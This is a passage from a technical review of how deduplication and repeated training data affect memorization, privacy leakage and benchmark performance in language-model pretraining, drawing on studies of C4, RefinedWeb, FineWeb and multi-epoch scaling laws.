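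Deduplication matters for privacy because someone could use a model to recover personal details from its training data. In the attack that Kandpal and colleagues studied, the attacker generates a large amount of text and then tries to identify which parts are copied from the training data. One method looks for text that the model predicts unusually well compared with a second model. The researchers rated these methods by AUC, the probability that a method scores a randomly chosen copied text higher than a randomly chosen new one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The best method reached 0.90 for sequences with many copies in the training data but was close to 0.5 for sequences that occurred only once.

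A method that does little better than guessing on average can still detect some copied sequences. When the researchers set the best method to flag only one new text in 1,000 by mistake, it caught about 10% of the copied sequences that had occurred once, compared with up to 60% of those with many copies. Deduplication therefore reduces the risk but does not make it safe to train on secrets. A password or medical record that appears on a single page has no duplicate to remove, and Lee and colleagues say that such data should never be in a training corpus.

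Kandpal and colleagues also tested two of the models that Lee's team had trained, one on the original C4 and one on C4 without repeated passages. They generated a million texts from each and counted the distinct 400-character sequences that came from the training data. The model trained on deduplicated text produced about one-twentieth as many. Two of the three detection methods were also much less effective on its output, but the third, which compares two models, worked almost as well as it did on the other model's output.

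Prompts make memorized text easier to extract. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, found that the amount of memorized text a model produces rises with the size of the model, the number of copies in training and the length of the prompt. All three relationships are log-linear. For the number of copies $d$, this means

$$\text{memorization} \approx a + b\log_{10} d$$

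where $a$ and $b$ are constants, so that each tenfold increase in copies adds about the same amount. This is a gentler curve than the cube law, but the two results do not conflict, because they measure different things. A prompt already directs the model to a particular passage, whereas without one the model has to arrive at the passage by itself. Carlini and colleagues warn that the pattern becomes more complicated when they compare different families of models.

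Later results for multilingual models are mostly similar. *Shared Path* (2025) describes tests of whether models could correctly continue a text for 15 tokens after prompts of 35, 85 and 135 tokens. Models generally reproduced more memorized text when given longer prompts. Among decoder-only models, which predict each token from the ones before it, larger models memorized more. Among the mT5 models, multilingual versions of T5, the largest memorized less than the next largest. Fifteen tokens is a short passage, and a model can sometimes complete a common phrase without having memorized the page.

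Outsiders cannot repeat these experiments on most current commercial models because the developers do not publish their training text. Current models can recite memorized text, as ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base did with the programming test HumanEval. Without knowing how many copies of HumanEval were in ERNIE's training data, no one can tell whether it memorizes more or less readily than the older models.

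### Near-copies also add to memory

Most deduplication methods look for exact repeats or for documents that share most of their wording. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) shows that a model can memorize a passage from copies that differ more than these methods allow. The researchers planted copies of artificial passages in a model's training data, replaced some tokens in each copy, and tested whether the model's behaviour revealed that it had seen the original passage.

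| Copies planted | Tokens replaced in each copy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 0.59 |
| 10 | none | 0.90 |
| 10 | 4 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 32, about a third of the passage | 0.68 |

Ten copies of a passage, each with four tokens changed, left almost as clear a trace in the model as ten exact copies. Even with about a third of the tokens changed, ten copies left a clearer trace than a single copy. The model seems to combine the parts that the copies share, which is why this effect is called mosaic memory.

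MinHash would miss many of these copies. Suppose one page consists of a 100-token passage, and a second page has the same passage with four widely spaced tokens replaced. Each page has 96 five-token shingles, and the replacements alter 20 of them, so the pages share 76 of 116 distinct shingles, a similarity of 0.66. The settings Lee's team used would match such a pair about 9% of the time, and FineWeb's about 38%. A search for repeated 50-token passages also misses the copy if no unchanged stretch is that long. The researchers spread the replacements evenly to evade this kind of search, and the model still memorized the passage to a significant degree.

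A corpus builder could use looser matching, but that would also delete otherwise different pages that share a template or a long quotation. Many near-copies on the web are much closer to each other than these artificial ones, which may be why ordinary deduplication reduced copying so much in the C4 experiment.

### Effects on benchmark scores

The developers of RefinedWeb ran the downstream tests that Lee's team had left out. They applied their deduplication methods, MinHash followed by the removal of repeated passages, to four existing corpora. They then trained 1-billion-parameter models on 27 billion tokens from each version and averaged their accuracy on six tasks. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* reports these results:

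| Corpus | Text removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSCAR 22.01 | 60.8% | 52.7% | 55.6% |
| The Pile | 45.3% | 53.4% | 54.5% |
| OSCAR 21.09 | 10.8% | 55.0% | 55.6% |
| C4 | 7.6% | 55.7% | 55.9% |

Deduplication raised the score on all four corpora, and the gain was larger where there were more duplicates to remove. C4's gain of 0.2 points is too small to mean much by itself. Rule-based filters gave less consistent results in the same experiment. They removed almost 40% of OSCAR 22.01 and lowered its score by 0.4 points.

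Deduplication also improved models trained on RefinedWeb. Filtering the text raised the 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 52.7% to 54.3%, and deduplicating the filtered text raised it to 56.2%. With 3-billion-parameter models, filtering raised accuracy from 57.4% to 58.2%, and deduplication raised it to 59.8%.

A separate test compared different ways of treating the repeated passages in RefinedWeb's filtered text. The scores are averages over three tasks.

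| Treatment of repeated passages | Without MinHash | With MinHash |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them in | 43.51 | 46.57 |
| Leave them in but do not train on them | 45.84 | 46.28 |
| Cut them out | 47.24 | 47.11 |
| Drop pages with too much repeated text | 47.97 | 47.25 |
| Drop any page with repeated text | 47.77 | 47.86 |

Every form of deduplication raised the score, by 2.3 to 4.5 points. Removing duplicated passages worked about as well without MinHash as with it, so someone who can run suffix-array deduplication may gain little on these tasks by adding MinHash. Leaving the passages in but not training on them helped least, perhaps because they still counted toward the fixed number of training tokens. RefinedWeb's developers also report that weaker MinHash settings, such as the 10 hashes used for the Pile, found fewer duplicates and led to worse models.

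These results seem to conflict with those from Pythia, a family of open models that EleutherAI trained on both the original Pile and a deduplicated version. Models trained on the two versions performed almost equally well. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* offers three possible explanations. Duplicates in a curated corpus may do less harm than web spam. Pythia's developers removed only 30% of the Pile, because they used MinHash without also removing repeated passages. Finally, their deduplicated corpus was too small for the planned training run, so they repeated part of it. RefinedWeb's developers did not test these explanations.

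Removing documents with similar meanings has a weaker record. While developing DCLM, Li and colleagues applied SemDeDup to about 100 million web pages. They grouped the pages by meaning into 11,000 clusters and discarded a quarter of the pages. The core score of a 1.4-billion-parameter model fell from 27.5 to 27.1, a drop no larger than the normal variation between runs that Yu and colleagues found with a smaller model. Li and colleagues suspect that the result depends on the embedding model used to measure similarity. They did not pursue the method, which would also have required too much compute for their full corpus.

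Other teams have had more success with semantic deduplication, or have at least chosen to use it. In *Beyond the Black Box*, a survey of research on how language models work, Gan, Ren and colleagues (2026) report that D4 sped up training and improved accuracy on downstream tasks. For MobileLLM-R2, Zhao and colleagues removed exact duplicates and then any document whose embedding was too similar to another's. The two steps removed 11.6% of the tokens in their pool, mostly because several of their source corpora come from Common Crawl. They describe no model trained without the semantic step, so its effect on MobileLLM-R2 is unknown.

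### Why removing more duplicates can hurt

The tests on RefinedWeb and other corpora suggest that builders should remove as many duplicates as they can. Penedo and colleagues expected the same when they began to deduplicate FineWeb. They ran MinHash across all 96 snapshots, starting with the newest and comparing each older snapshot with the text they had already kept. This reduced 36 trillion tokens to 4 trillion. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 350 billion of these tokens scored only slightly better than one trained on text that had not been deduplicated, and far below one trained on RefinedWeb.

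To find out why, they examined a snapshot from late 2013. Deduplication against newer snapshots had removed about 460 billion of its tokens and left only 31 billion. They deduplicated the removed text on its own, which reduced it to 171 billion tokens, then trained one model on that and another on the surviving text. The model trained on the removed text did better, and samples of the surviving text contained more adverts and keyword lists.

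Deduplicating across snapshots can lower the share of useful pages in a corpus. Suppose each of ten snapshots contains the same 50 useful pages, along with 50 new spam pages that disappear before the next crawl. If the builder deduplicates each snapshot separately, half of the pages in the corpus are useful. If the builder keeps only one copy of each page across all ten snapshots, 50 useful pages remain among 500 spam pages, and only 9% of the corpus is useful. Nearly all the useful pages in the older snapshots are removed because newer snapshots contain them too. Every useful page is still in the corpus, but the model trains on each one much less often relative to the spam.

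Penedo and colleagues therefore ran MinHash on each snapshot separately. This left 20 trillion tokens, and a model trained on a sample of them matched the performance of one trained on RefinedWeb. They then took this version and tried four milder ways to remove duplicates across its snapshots.

| Further step | Tokens left |
|---|---|
| None | 20 trillion |
| Keep one page per URL | 5.6 trillion |
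| Keep one copy of each line | 4.4 trillion |
| Keep one copy of each three-line span | 3.7 trillion |
| Keep one copy of each line of 10 or more words, then drop pages with fewer than three sentences | 2.9 trillion |

All four made the models worse. Penedo and colleagues suggest that most of the benefit of deduplication comes from removing huge clusters with hundreds of thousands of copies. They think that removing clusters with fewer than about 100 copies, roughly the number of snapshots, may do harm, and that improved filtering may work better for those pages.

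This would also explain part of RefinedWeb's results. The models in those tests trained on 27 billion tokens from a much larger corpus, so their training data would rarely have included both copies of a page that occurred twice, but it would have included many copies of a template that occurred 100,000 times. The gains at this scale therefore probably come mostly from removing such templates.

But deduplicating across snapshots does not always produce a worse corpus. RefinedWeb's developers did this, and their corpus performed as well as the version of FineWeb that Penedo's team deduplicated one snapshot at a time. Olmo 3's developers also removed duplicates across all their snapshots. One likely reason the results differ is filtering, since removing most of the spam leaves less of it to outnumber the useful pages.

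### Why short training runs hide duplicates

The FineWeb comparison has another weakness, which Penedo and colleagues examine themselves. A small random sample contains few duplicates even if the full corpus has many. They imagine an extreme case with 100 identical snapshots of 200 billion tokens each. If a training run uses a random fraction $f$ of all the text, the probability that a page in the sample has at least one other copy there is

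$$P = 1-(1-f)^{99}$$

| Length of training run | Fraction of corpus | Pages with another copy in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| 28 billion tokens | 0.14% | 13% |
| 350 billion tokens | 1.75% | 83% |
| 1 trillion tokens | 5% | 99% |

The team used 28 billion tokens for its filtering experiments but 350 billion to test deduplication, because 28 billion would have been too few. Even a 350-billion-token run on this imaginary corpus would include each page fewer than twice on average, while a run on all 20 trillion tokens would include each page 100 times. The experiment supports deduplicating each snapshot separately for runs that use a small part of the corpus, but a developer who plans to use most of it would face far more repetition.

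### Using copy counts as a sign of quality

If long-lived pages are often better than short-lived ones, the number of copies is useful information, and deleting every duplicate discards it. A page in many snapshots belongs to a site that someone has kept online for years. An article on several sites was good enough for other people to republish. But the 2013 experiment does not separate these two kinds of copies, so it gives no direct evidence that republished pages are better.

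A high number of copies can also indicate low quality. Licences, navigation text and adverts are copied more than almost anything else, and Carlini and colleagues note that repeated text which models easily memorize is often low quality. A sensible deduplication rule therefore has to treat a page with five copies differently from one with 50,000.

Wang and colleagues tested a deduplication rule on FineWeb-Edu that keeps several copies of short passages that occur a moderate number of times, but only one copy of long or extremely common passages. They trained a 30-billion-parameter model on 295 billion tokens from each of six versions of the corpus. The versions whose sizes they report each had at least 800 billion tokens, so those runs did not have to repeat the corpus.

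| Version of FineWeb-Edu | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | GSM8K | MMLU | Average of eight tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 25.87 | 78.75 | 32.17 | 58.67 | 51.89 |
| MinHash across the whole corpus | 27.65 | 77.92 | 29.74 | 57.71 | 51.51 |
| MinHash, then suffix arrays | 28.67 | 78.06 | 33.51 | 60.03 | 52.79 |
| MinHash, then one copy of each passage | 24.32 | 77.36 | 34.42 | 60.23 | 52.14 |
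| MinHash, then the new rule | 28.14 | 78.89 | 33.51 | 59.43 | 52.90 |
| The new rule alone | 27.01 | 78.06 | 36.19 | 60.78 | 52.92 |

Natural Questions and TriviaQA test factual knowledge, and GSM8K tests school mathematics. Running MinHash on the whole corpus slightly lowered the average, which agrees with the FineWeb result. Spam is unlikely to be the main cause, because a quality classifier had already selected these pages. But the difference is only 0.38 points, and the researchers report a single run for each version.

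The new rule scored 0.76 points higher than keeping one copy of each passage. Both versions used the same program to find duplicates, so the difference must come from how many copies remained or from chance. The rule's lead over suffix arrays is about 0.1 points, too small to show which is better. All four versions with repeated passages removed did better than the published corpus, whether or not MinHash had run first. Removing repetition within pages therefore seems more useful for FineWeb-Edu than removing more whole pages.

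The same team also tried the rule on web pages containing code, where it removed about 11% of the tokens. The average score on five tests rose from 37.98 to 41.40, and the score on HumanEval+, a stricter version of HumanEval, rose from 51.53 to 57.06. The team compared the results only with text that had received no further deduplication, so the gains show that removing repeated passages helps, but not that this rule works better than other ways of removing them.

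A builder can also keep every document and change how often it appears in training. Wang and colleagues describe two such methods. SoftDedup gives less weight to documents made up of common text, and the builders of FineWeb2, FineWeb's successor, used information about clusters of duplicates to decide how often to sample pages. Neither method has to delete documents, so a builder can change the weights later if they turn out to be too severe.

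### What deduplication can take away

Some repetition is useful. A famous speech appears on many pages because people quote it, and a model should be able to quote it correctly. When Lee and colleagues measured copying, they counted such a quotation the same way as a leaked phone number or a common phrase, so their tenfold reduction includes some text that users would want a model to remember. Lee and colleagues did not measure how much.

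Lee and colleagues warn that removing repeated passages can also delete credits. Suppose 40 websites reprint different extracts from a book, each followed by the same long paragraph naming the author, publisher and translator. Deduplication keeps the extracts because they differ, but deletes most or all copies of the paragraph. The model then learns the author's words with little indication of who wrote them. Lee's team did not test how often this happens.

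Some tasks require memorization, including closed-book question answering, in which a model has to answer from memory. A fact that appears on many pages is easier to learn than one that appears once. Deduplication removes repeated sentences that would have reinforced a fact, though it leaves mentions of the fact in different words.

The results from FineWeb-Edu give some support to this concern. Of the six versions, the one with a single copy of each passage had the lowest scores on both tests of factual knowledge, Natural Questions and TriviaQA. Its Natural Questions score was 24.32, compared with 27.65 before the extra copies were removed. But the loss was not confined to recalling facts, since this version also had the lowest score on the mathematics test MATH. It had the second-highest scores on GSM8K and MMLU. It would take more runs to show whether extra copies help a model remember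 facts, because MinHash, which also removes copies, had raised the Natural Questions score and lowered the TriviaQA score.

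## How much repetition training can bear

Training on a corpus for more than one epoch repeats text even if the corpus contains no duplicates. Developers do this because good text is scarce. Strictly filtered corpora such as DCLM contain far fewer distinct tokens than the longest training runs use.

Studies of repetition seem to disagree about how much harm it does, largely because they repeated text in different ways. Training on a small part of a corpus hundreds of times and the rest once can do far more damage than training on the whole corpus for four epochs, even when repeats make up a much smaller share of the training tokens.

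### Several epochs over the whole corpus

Raffel and colleagues tested heavy repetition when they built T5. They kept the training run at about 34 billion tokens but cut the dataset so that it repeated 64, 256, 1,024 or 4,096 times. The smallest dataset had about 8 million tokens. As the dataset shrank, scores on downstream tasks fell while the model got much better at predicting its training text, which suggests that it was memorizing the data. The effects were limited at 64 repeats. The team concluded that some repetition might be harmless, but recommended large datasets anyway because unlabelled text was cheap.

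In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) trained about 400 models on subsets of C4 to measure the effect of fewer repeats. When they trained the largest model, with 8.7 billion parameters, for four epochs on 44 billion tokens, its loss (average prediction error on held-out text) was only 0.5% higher than after one epoch on 178 billion unique tokens. They also tested 4.2-billion-parameter models on 19 language tasks. Scores did not differ significantly up to about four epochs, but began to drop beyond that.

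They summarized the results in a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of training data. The usual version treats every token as new. Muennighoff and colleagues replaced the number of tokens with a smaller number, the effective data $D'$, on the assumption that each pass through the corpus is worth a fixed fraction of the pass before it. If the corpus has $U$ tokens and the model repeats it $R$ times after the first epoch, then

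$$D' = U + U R^{*}\left(1-e^{-R/R^{*}}\right)$$

The constant $R^{*}$ came out at 15.4, which means that each pass is worth about 6% less than the one before. Four epochs are three repeats, so

$$D' = U\left(1+15.4\left(1-e^{-3/15.4}\right)\right) \approx 3.73\,U$$

Four epochs on 44 billion tokens are therefore equivalent to about 164 billion tokens of fresh text. The formula gives the following values for other numbers of epochs.

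| Epochs | Worth in fresh text | Value of the last epoch, compared with the first |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.97 times the corpus | 97% |
| 4 | 3.73 times | 85% |
| 8 | 6.62 times | 66% |
| 16 | 10.6 times | 39% |
| 40 | 15.2 times | 8% |

The total never exceeds 16.4 times the corpus, however long the training lasts. The formula also does not allow for an extra epoch making a model worse, although this happened in some of the experiments. Muennighoff and colleagues excluded those runs when fitting the constants, and they report that the formula badly underestimates the loss of models that failed in this way, such as those trained for 44 epochs. The formula is a reasonable guide for a handful of epochs but too optimistic for dozens.

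### Why the limit depends on the size of the model

Four epochs is not a universal limit. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, trained models with 23 million to 361 million parameters on web text for up to 16 epochs. They compared each one with a model of the same size that had trained on the same number of tokens, all of them new. The extra loss from repetition depended almost entirely on one quantity:

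$$z = \frac{(E-1)\,N}{U}, \qquad \text{extra loss} \approx 0.0203\, z^{1.07}\ \text{bits per byte}$$

Here $E$ is the number of epochs, $N$ the number of parameters and $U$ the number of distinct tokens. The harm from repetition therefore grows with the number of extra epochs and shrinks with the number of distinct tokens per parameter.

Suppose a developer trains on 20 tokens per parameter, as the Chinchilla study recommended. With four epochs, the model has five distinct tokens per parameter, so $z$ is 3/5 and the extra loss is about 0.012 bits per byte. With 16 epochs, it has only 1.25, so $z$ is 12 and the extra loss is about 0.29 bits per byte, which is a large increase. At 300 tokens per parameter, 16 epochs add only about 0.016 bits per byte, slightly more than four epochs add at 20 tokens per parameter. Developers now often train on far more than 300 tokens per parameter, which is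 outside the range of this experiment.

The same quantity explains why some studies find that larger models tolerate less repetition and others do not. When Chai and Xiong trained models of different sizes on the same billion tokens, the number of epochs that gave the lowest loss fell from about 15 at 127 million parameters to about 4 at 2 billion. When they increased the amount of text in proportion to model size, the best number for web pages stayed at about 4 at every size from 23 million to 1.2 billion parameters. A developer who moves to a larger model without more text should therefore plan fewer epochs.

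Where the comparison was possible, about a quarter of the repeated runs ended with a higher loss than a single-epoch run on the same text. The formula of Muennighoff and colleagues cannot represent this result. If computing power increases but the corpus cannot grow, Muennighoff and colleagues recommend increasing the number of epochs somewhat faster than model size, while Chai and Xiong recommend increasing both at about the same rate, and stopping at five or six epochs in the cases they worked out.

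Chai and Xiong trained small models and measured only loss, so their exact numbers may not carry over to larger models or to benchmark scores. They also used none of the usual protections against memorization, so repetition did more harm in their experiments than it needs to.

### Stronger regularization

Such protections are called regularization. One common method is weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each training step. Only weights that remain useful stay large, which makes it harder for the model to store the details of individual pages. Chai and Xiong cite a 2026 study by Lovelace and colleagues in which weight decay reduced the harm from repetition. They also cite Kim and colleagues (2026), who combined strong weight decay with ensembling, in which several separately trained models make a prediction together. With this combination, loss on a fixed corpus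 could keep falling as the models grew. The point at which repetition stops helping therefore depends partly on the training method.

Another approach is to change the text a little at each pass. A tokenizer normally splits a word the same way every time. BPE-dropout makes the splits partly random, so "repotting" might be "repot" and "ting" in one epoch and "re", "pott" and "ing" in the next. Chai and Xiong tried this on models with 45 million parameters.

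| Epochs | Change in loss with random splitting (bits per byte) |
|---|---|
| 1 | +0.021 |
| 4 | +0.010 |
| 8 | −0.022 |
| 16 | −0.154 |

Random splitting was harmful when there was little repetition to protect against, but it helped a lot at 16 epochs. Even then, the model's loss was higher than after four epochs.

A more radical option is to train a diffusion language model, which learns to restore hidden words anywhere in a passage instead of predicting the next one. The hidden words can differ in every epoch. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) uses Muennighoff's formula to compare how much the two kinds of model gain from repeated text, and finds that diffusion does better when text is scarce. T5 also learned by filling gaps, which may be one reason 64 repeats harmed it so little.

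### A small part, many times

The results are very different when only part of the corpus repeats. In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) trained models on 100 billion tokens each. In their main experiment, 90% of the tokens were new and the other 10% came from a small pool of text that the model read repeatedly. They varied the size of the pool but kept its share of the tokens at 10%, so a smaller pool meant more repeats.

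Repeating a large pool of data a few times, or a tiny pool very many times, did little harm. The damage peaked between these extremes. For a model with 800 million parameters, the worst case was a pool equal to 0.1% of the training tokens, repeated about 100 times so that it made up about 10% of training. The model then performed like one with about 400 million parameters, or 340 million by another of the study's estimates. Leaving out the repeated 10% would have done much less harm.

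Hernandez and colleagues suggest that memorizing the pool uses up capacity that the model needs for everything else. They support this with some rough arithmetic. A model with 800 million parameters has a loss of about 2.0 per token, a model half its size has a loss of about 2.2, and perfectly memorized text has a loss of 0. If the larger model memorizes the pool at the price of performing like the smaller one on all other text, its average loss during training is

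$$0.9\times 2.2 + 0.1\times 0 = 1.98$$

This average loss is slightly below 2.0. Because training lowers the average loss, it can push the model towards memorizing even though the model gets worse at everything new. A large pool with few repeats is too big to memorize, while a tiny pool is easy to memorize and uses little of the model's capacity. Only a pool of intermediate size is small enough to memorize but large enough to use much of that capacity.

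Repeated data also harmed models' ability to copy more than their ability to predict ordinary text. The copying test used the first paragraph of a Harry Potter novel repeated eleven times in a row, which is easy to predict for any model that can copy from earlier in the text. When 3% of the training tokens were repeats, at the worst repeat count, models did as badly on this test as models a third of their size. On ordinary text, the damage was equivalent to a reduction in size of at most 15%. In one very simple model trained with repeats, the probability of completing "Pot" as "Potters" late in the paragraph was below 4%, compared with over 97% for the same model trained without them.

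Copying of this kind depends largely on induction heads, small circuits that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict whatever followed it. Hernandez and colleagues found that repetition damaged these circuits more than overall performance. This fits their explanation that memorizing the repeated text displaces more general abilities, since copying works on any text. But they could not show exactly how this displacement happens.

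Extended to models with hundreds of billions of parameters, the trend Hernandez and colleagues found implied that training on some text just twice would do significant harm. They expected the real damage to be smaller, because every model in their study trained on 100 billion tokens regardless of size, and developers train large models on far more text.

### The most damaging number of repeats

Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, but increased the number of training tokens with model size, using 20 tokens per parameter in the standard runs. They trained models of six sizes, from 34 million to 344 million parameters, on a deduplicated version of FineWeb-Edu. As before, 10% of the tokens came from a repeated pool, with copies scattered at random through the training text.

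For the largest model, this comes to 20 × 344 million, or 6.88 billion tokens, of which 688 million were repeats. Loss was highest when the model trained on each document in the pool about 155 times, so the pool contained 688 million / 155, or about 4.4 million tokens, less than a thousandth of the training run.

| | Smallest model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 34 million | 344 million |
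| Training tokens | 680 million | 6.88 billion |
| Tokens from the repeated pool | 68 million | 688 million |
| Most damaging number of repeats | about 1,400 | about 155 |
| Size of the pool at that point | about 49,000 tokens | about 4.4 million tokens |
| Computing power wasted | 19% | 33% |

At the peak, loss was only 1% to 4% higher than without repetition. The wasted computing power is much larger because loss falls so slowly as training gets longer. Chudnovsky and colleagues fitted a curve to their runs without repeats:

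$$L(C) = 2.365 + 6.647\times10^{5}\,C^{-0.317}$$

where $C$ is the number of computing operations. The largest model used about $1.42\times10^{19}$, for which the curve gives a loss of 2.93. The worst repeat count raised this to about 3.01. According to the curve, a run without repeats would have reached 3.01 with about two-thirds of the computing power, so the other third bought nothing.

As the models grew, the most damaging pool grew faster than the token budget. Between the smallest and the largest model, the number of training tokens rose tenfold and the size of the worst pool about ninetyfold. (The paper describes this as faster than computing power, but its own fit has the pool growing as $C^{0.93}$, which is slightly slower.) The most damaging number of repeats fell almost in proportion to model size:

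$$R_{\text{peak}} \approx 2.31\times10^{10}\, N^{-0.96}$$

For a model with 8 billion parameters, this would give about seven repeats, well within the range that developers use on purpose. There are two good reasons not to take that number literally. First, at around 60 billion parameters the formula gives a single pass over the data, with no repetition, so the trend has to break down somewhere. Second, 29 of the smallest model's 34 million parameters only store the vocabulary, compared with about half in the largest model. Without these parameters, the models differ in size by a factor of 34 instead of 10, and the peak declines much less steeply.

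By contrast, Chai and Xiong found that repetition raised the loss on web text less in larger models. They again used 20 tokens per parameter, and took half of the training tokens from a pool that the model read eight times. The extra loss fell from 0.032 bits per byte at 45 million parameters to 0.022 at 1.2 billion. It should have risen if larger models were close to their worst repeat count at eight readings. When half the tokens came from text read twice, the extra loss was at most 0.004 at any size.

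The evidence that a peak exists is stronger than the evidence for its height. Chudnovsky and colleagues trained only one model per setting and fitted the three constants of their loss curve to just six runs, so the figure of one-third is approximate. But the peak appeared at all six model sizes, and Hernandez's team had found it in separate experiments.

### A simple model of the peak

To test whether the peak is peculiar to language models, Chudnovsky and colleagues then looked for it in linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of features. In their version, the number depends on many features, but the regression uses only some of them. The influence of the omitted features looks like random error, and the regression partly fits it as if it were a pattern in the features it uses.

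With independent examples, these errors tend to cancel. Ten independent errors of typical size 1 add up to only about 3.2 (the square root of 10), because some are positive and some negative. Ten copies of one example all contain the same error, so they add up to 10. In the mathematics, an example with $r$ copies counts $r$ times in the fit but $r^2$ times in the error. The expected error on new examples is proportional to

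$$1+\operatorname{tr}\!\left(B^{-1}\left(C_u+r^2C_d\right)B^{-1}\right), \qquad B=C_u+rC_d$$

where $C_u$ and $C_d$ are matrices that summarize the visible features of the unique and the repeated examples, and the trace, tr, adds up the resulting error over all the weights.

When $r$ is small, $r^2$ is not much larger than $r$, and repetition does little harm. When $r$ is very large, the pool of repeated examples is tiny and the model fits them almost exactly, but this distorts its predictions only for the few combinations of features that occur in those examples. At intermediate values of $r$, the pool is large enough to affect predictions for many combinations, and each example is repeated often enough to distort them badly.

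The formula is exact, but the researchers found the peak by computing it for particular cases and did not prove that it always occurs. As the program is given more features, the worst pool gets larger, as it did with larger language models. The regression has no layers, words or gradual training, so repetition can produce such a peak without them. The regression cannot be used to predict where the peak will be in a real model.

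### When different texts count as repeats

All these experiments used exact copies. In *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) argue that what counts as a repeat depends on the model. A small model may learn quite different things from an English article and its French translation because they share few words, while a model that understands both languages may learn much the same from each.

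To test this, they took 1,000 documents and made altered versions, including translations into Chinese, French and German. For each text they computed the gradient, the list of small changes that training on the text would make to the model's weights. They then measured how closely the gradients of each original and its altered version pointed in the same direction. In small models, the gradient mostly reflected language and capitalization, and a translation could be less similar to its original than an unrelated English text was. In more capable models, translations were clearly more similar to their originals than unrelated texts were.

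The effect on training can be put into a formula. Suppose a corpus has $n$ documents with $K$ different meanings, all equally common, and let $\rho$ be the similarity of the gradients of two documents that mean the same. The corpus then teaches the model about as much as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+\rho\,(n-1)/K}$$

independent documents. Ten million documents with a million meanings are worth about 5 million if $\rho$ is 0.1, but only 1.7 million if $\rho$ is 0.5. The same corpus is thus effectively smaller for a more capable model.

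Larger corpora also contain more texts with close neighbours. Kazdan and colleagues embedded 190 million documents from the deduplicated FineWeb-Edu, drew samples of 10,000 to 100 million, and measured each document's similarity to its nearest neighbour. Similarity rose with sample size along a power law up to about a million documents. Beyond about 10 million, near neighbours became much more common than the power law predicted. In *Recycling the Web*, Nguyen's corpus of rewritten pages, the same departure appeared in samples a tenth as large, which suggests that the synthetic text is less varied.

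Close neighbours are not always duplicates, though. The embedding model is also fairly small, and the researchers acknowledge that it uses the embedding space unevenly, so some of the crowding could come from how it represents texts.

The evidence that semantic duplicates harm training is indirect. Kazdan and colleagues lacked the compute to train models large enough to recognize them, so they used exact repeats as a stand-in, which they describe as a worst case. They sampled training documents with replacement from pools of 100,000 to 100 million. Small models did about as well with a small pool as with an unlimited one, but the penalty rose quickly for larger models. However, the larger models also trained on more text. The largest trained on about ten times as many tokens as the smallest, and so trained on each document in a given pool about ten times as often. The experiment shows that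 tests on small models can miss the harm from a limited corpus, but not that a translation, which also teaches the model something about another language, does as much harm as a second copy.

### Choosing what to repeat

A developer who runs short of good text can repeat the best documents or add worse ones. The formula from Muennighoff and colleagues can be used to compare these options roughly. A fourth pass over a document is worth about 85% as much as the first, so it is a better use of training time than new text worth half as much per token. By the tenth pass, the value has fallen to about 58%, which is much closer to that of the new text.

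Muennighoff and colleagues also tested this by keeping the quarter of C4 that a language model trained on Wikipedia predicted best, which left 44 billion tokens, and training on it for nearly two epochs. The model did better on the 19 tasks than one trained on unselected text for a single epoch. Repeating a deduplicated version of 21 billion tokens four times brought no such gain. Selecting for quality can therefore be worth the repetition it causes, at least when the repetition is mild. Nemotron-CC similarly controls how often each quality tier appears in training.

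The favoured documents then become a repeated part of a larger corpus, as in the experiments by Hernandez and colleagues, who therefore warned developers of large models about overusing sources such as Wikipedia and books. The worst cases in those experiments repeated a very small pool of data a hundred times or more. Developers usually repeat data far less than that on purpose, but they may not know the true count. If deduplication leaves five copies of an article and the developer uses its source four times, the model trains on the article 20 times. A short trial of a mixture can miss this problem because it may end before any source repeats.

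How the developer arranges the repeats also matters. Chai and Xiong found that reading each portion of the corpus several times in a row raised loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte, compared with going through the whole corpus before starting again. Spreading the same number of extra readings over more documents helped a little. Some kinds of text bear repetition better than others. In small models trained on a single source for 16 epochs, loss on program code ended 0.16 bits per byte above its lowest point, while loss on books had not risen. Code is more repetitive to begin with, so a developer who repeats books four times should not assume that code can be repeated as often.

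In experiments by Hernandez and colleagues, repetition did the most damage around the point where the model's loss on the repeated text approached zero. They suggest that developers check for this during training. If loss on a repeated source drops towards zero while loss on new text stalls or rises, the model is probably memorizing that source, and the developer should repeat it less.

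## Web text alone compared with books, Wikipedia and mixtures such as the Pile

Developers often repeat Wikipedia and books during training because they consider them better than ordinary web pages. Much of the evidence that they are better comes from comparisons with the lightly cleaned crawls of 2019 and 2020. Filtering has since improved so much that, in one test, adding books, Wikipedia and code to well-filtered web text lowered the average score. But such averages mostly leave out the tasks that specialized sources help with.

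### T5's six corpora

To compare kinds of text, Raffel and colleagues trained the same 220-million-parameter model on six corpora, for about 34 billion tokens each. Besides C4, they used English web pages not filtered by C4's cleaning rules, C4 pages from known news sites, and an imitation of WebText that kept only pages Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The last two were English Wikipedia alone and Wikipedia with the Toronto Books Corpus, a collection of e-books. Google had trained BERT, an earlier language model, on that combination.

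| Corpus | Size | GLUE | SQuAD | SuperGLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 745 GB | 83.28 | 80.88 | 71.36 |
| C4 without cleaning rules | 6.1 TB | 81.46 | 78.78 | 68.04 |
| News | 35 GB | 83.83 | 80.39 | 72.38 |
| Pages linked on Reddit | 17 GB | 84.03 | 81.42 | 71.40 |
| Wikipedia | 16 GB | 81.85 | 81.29 | 68.01 |
| Wikipedia and books | 20 GB | 83.65 | 82.08 | 73.24 |
| Standard deviation of ten C4 runs | | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.42 |

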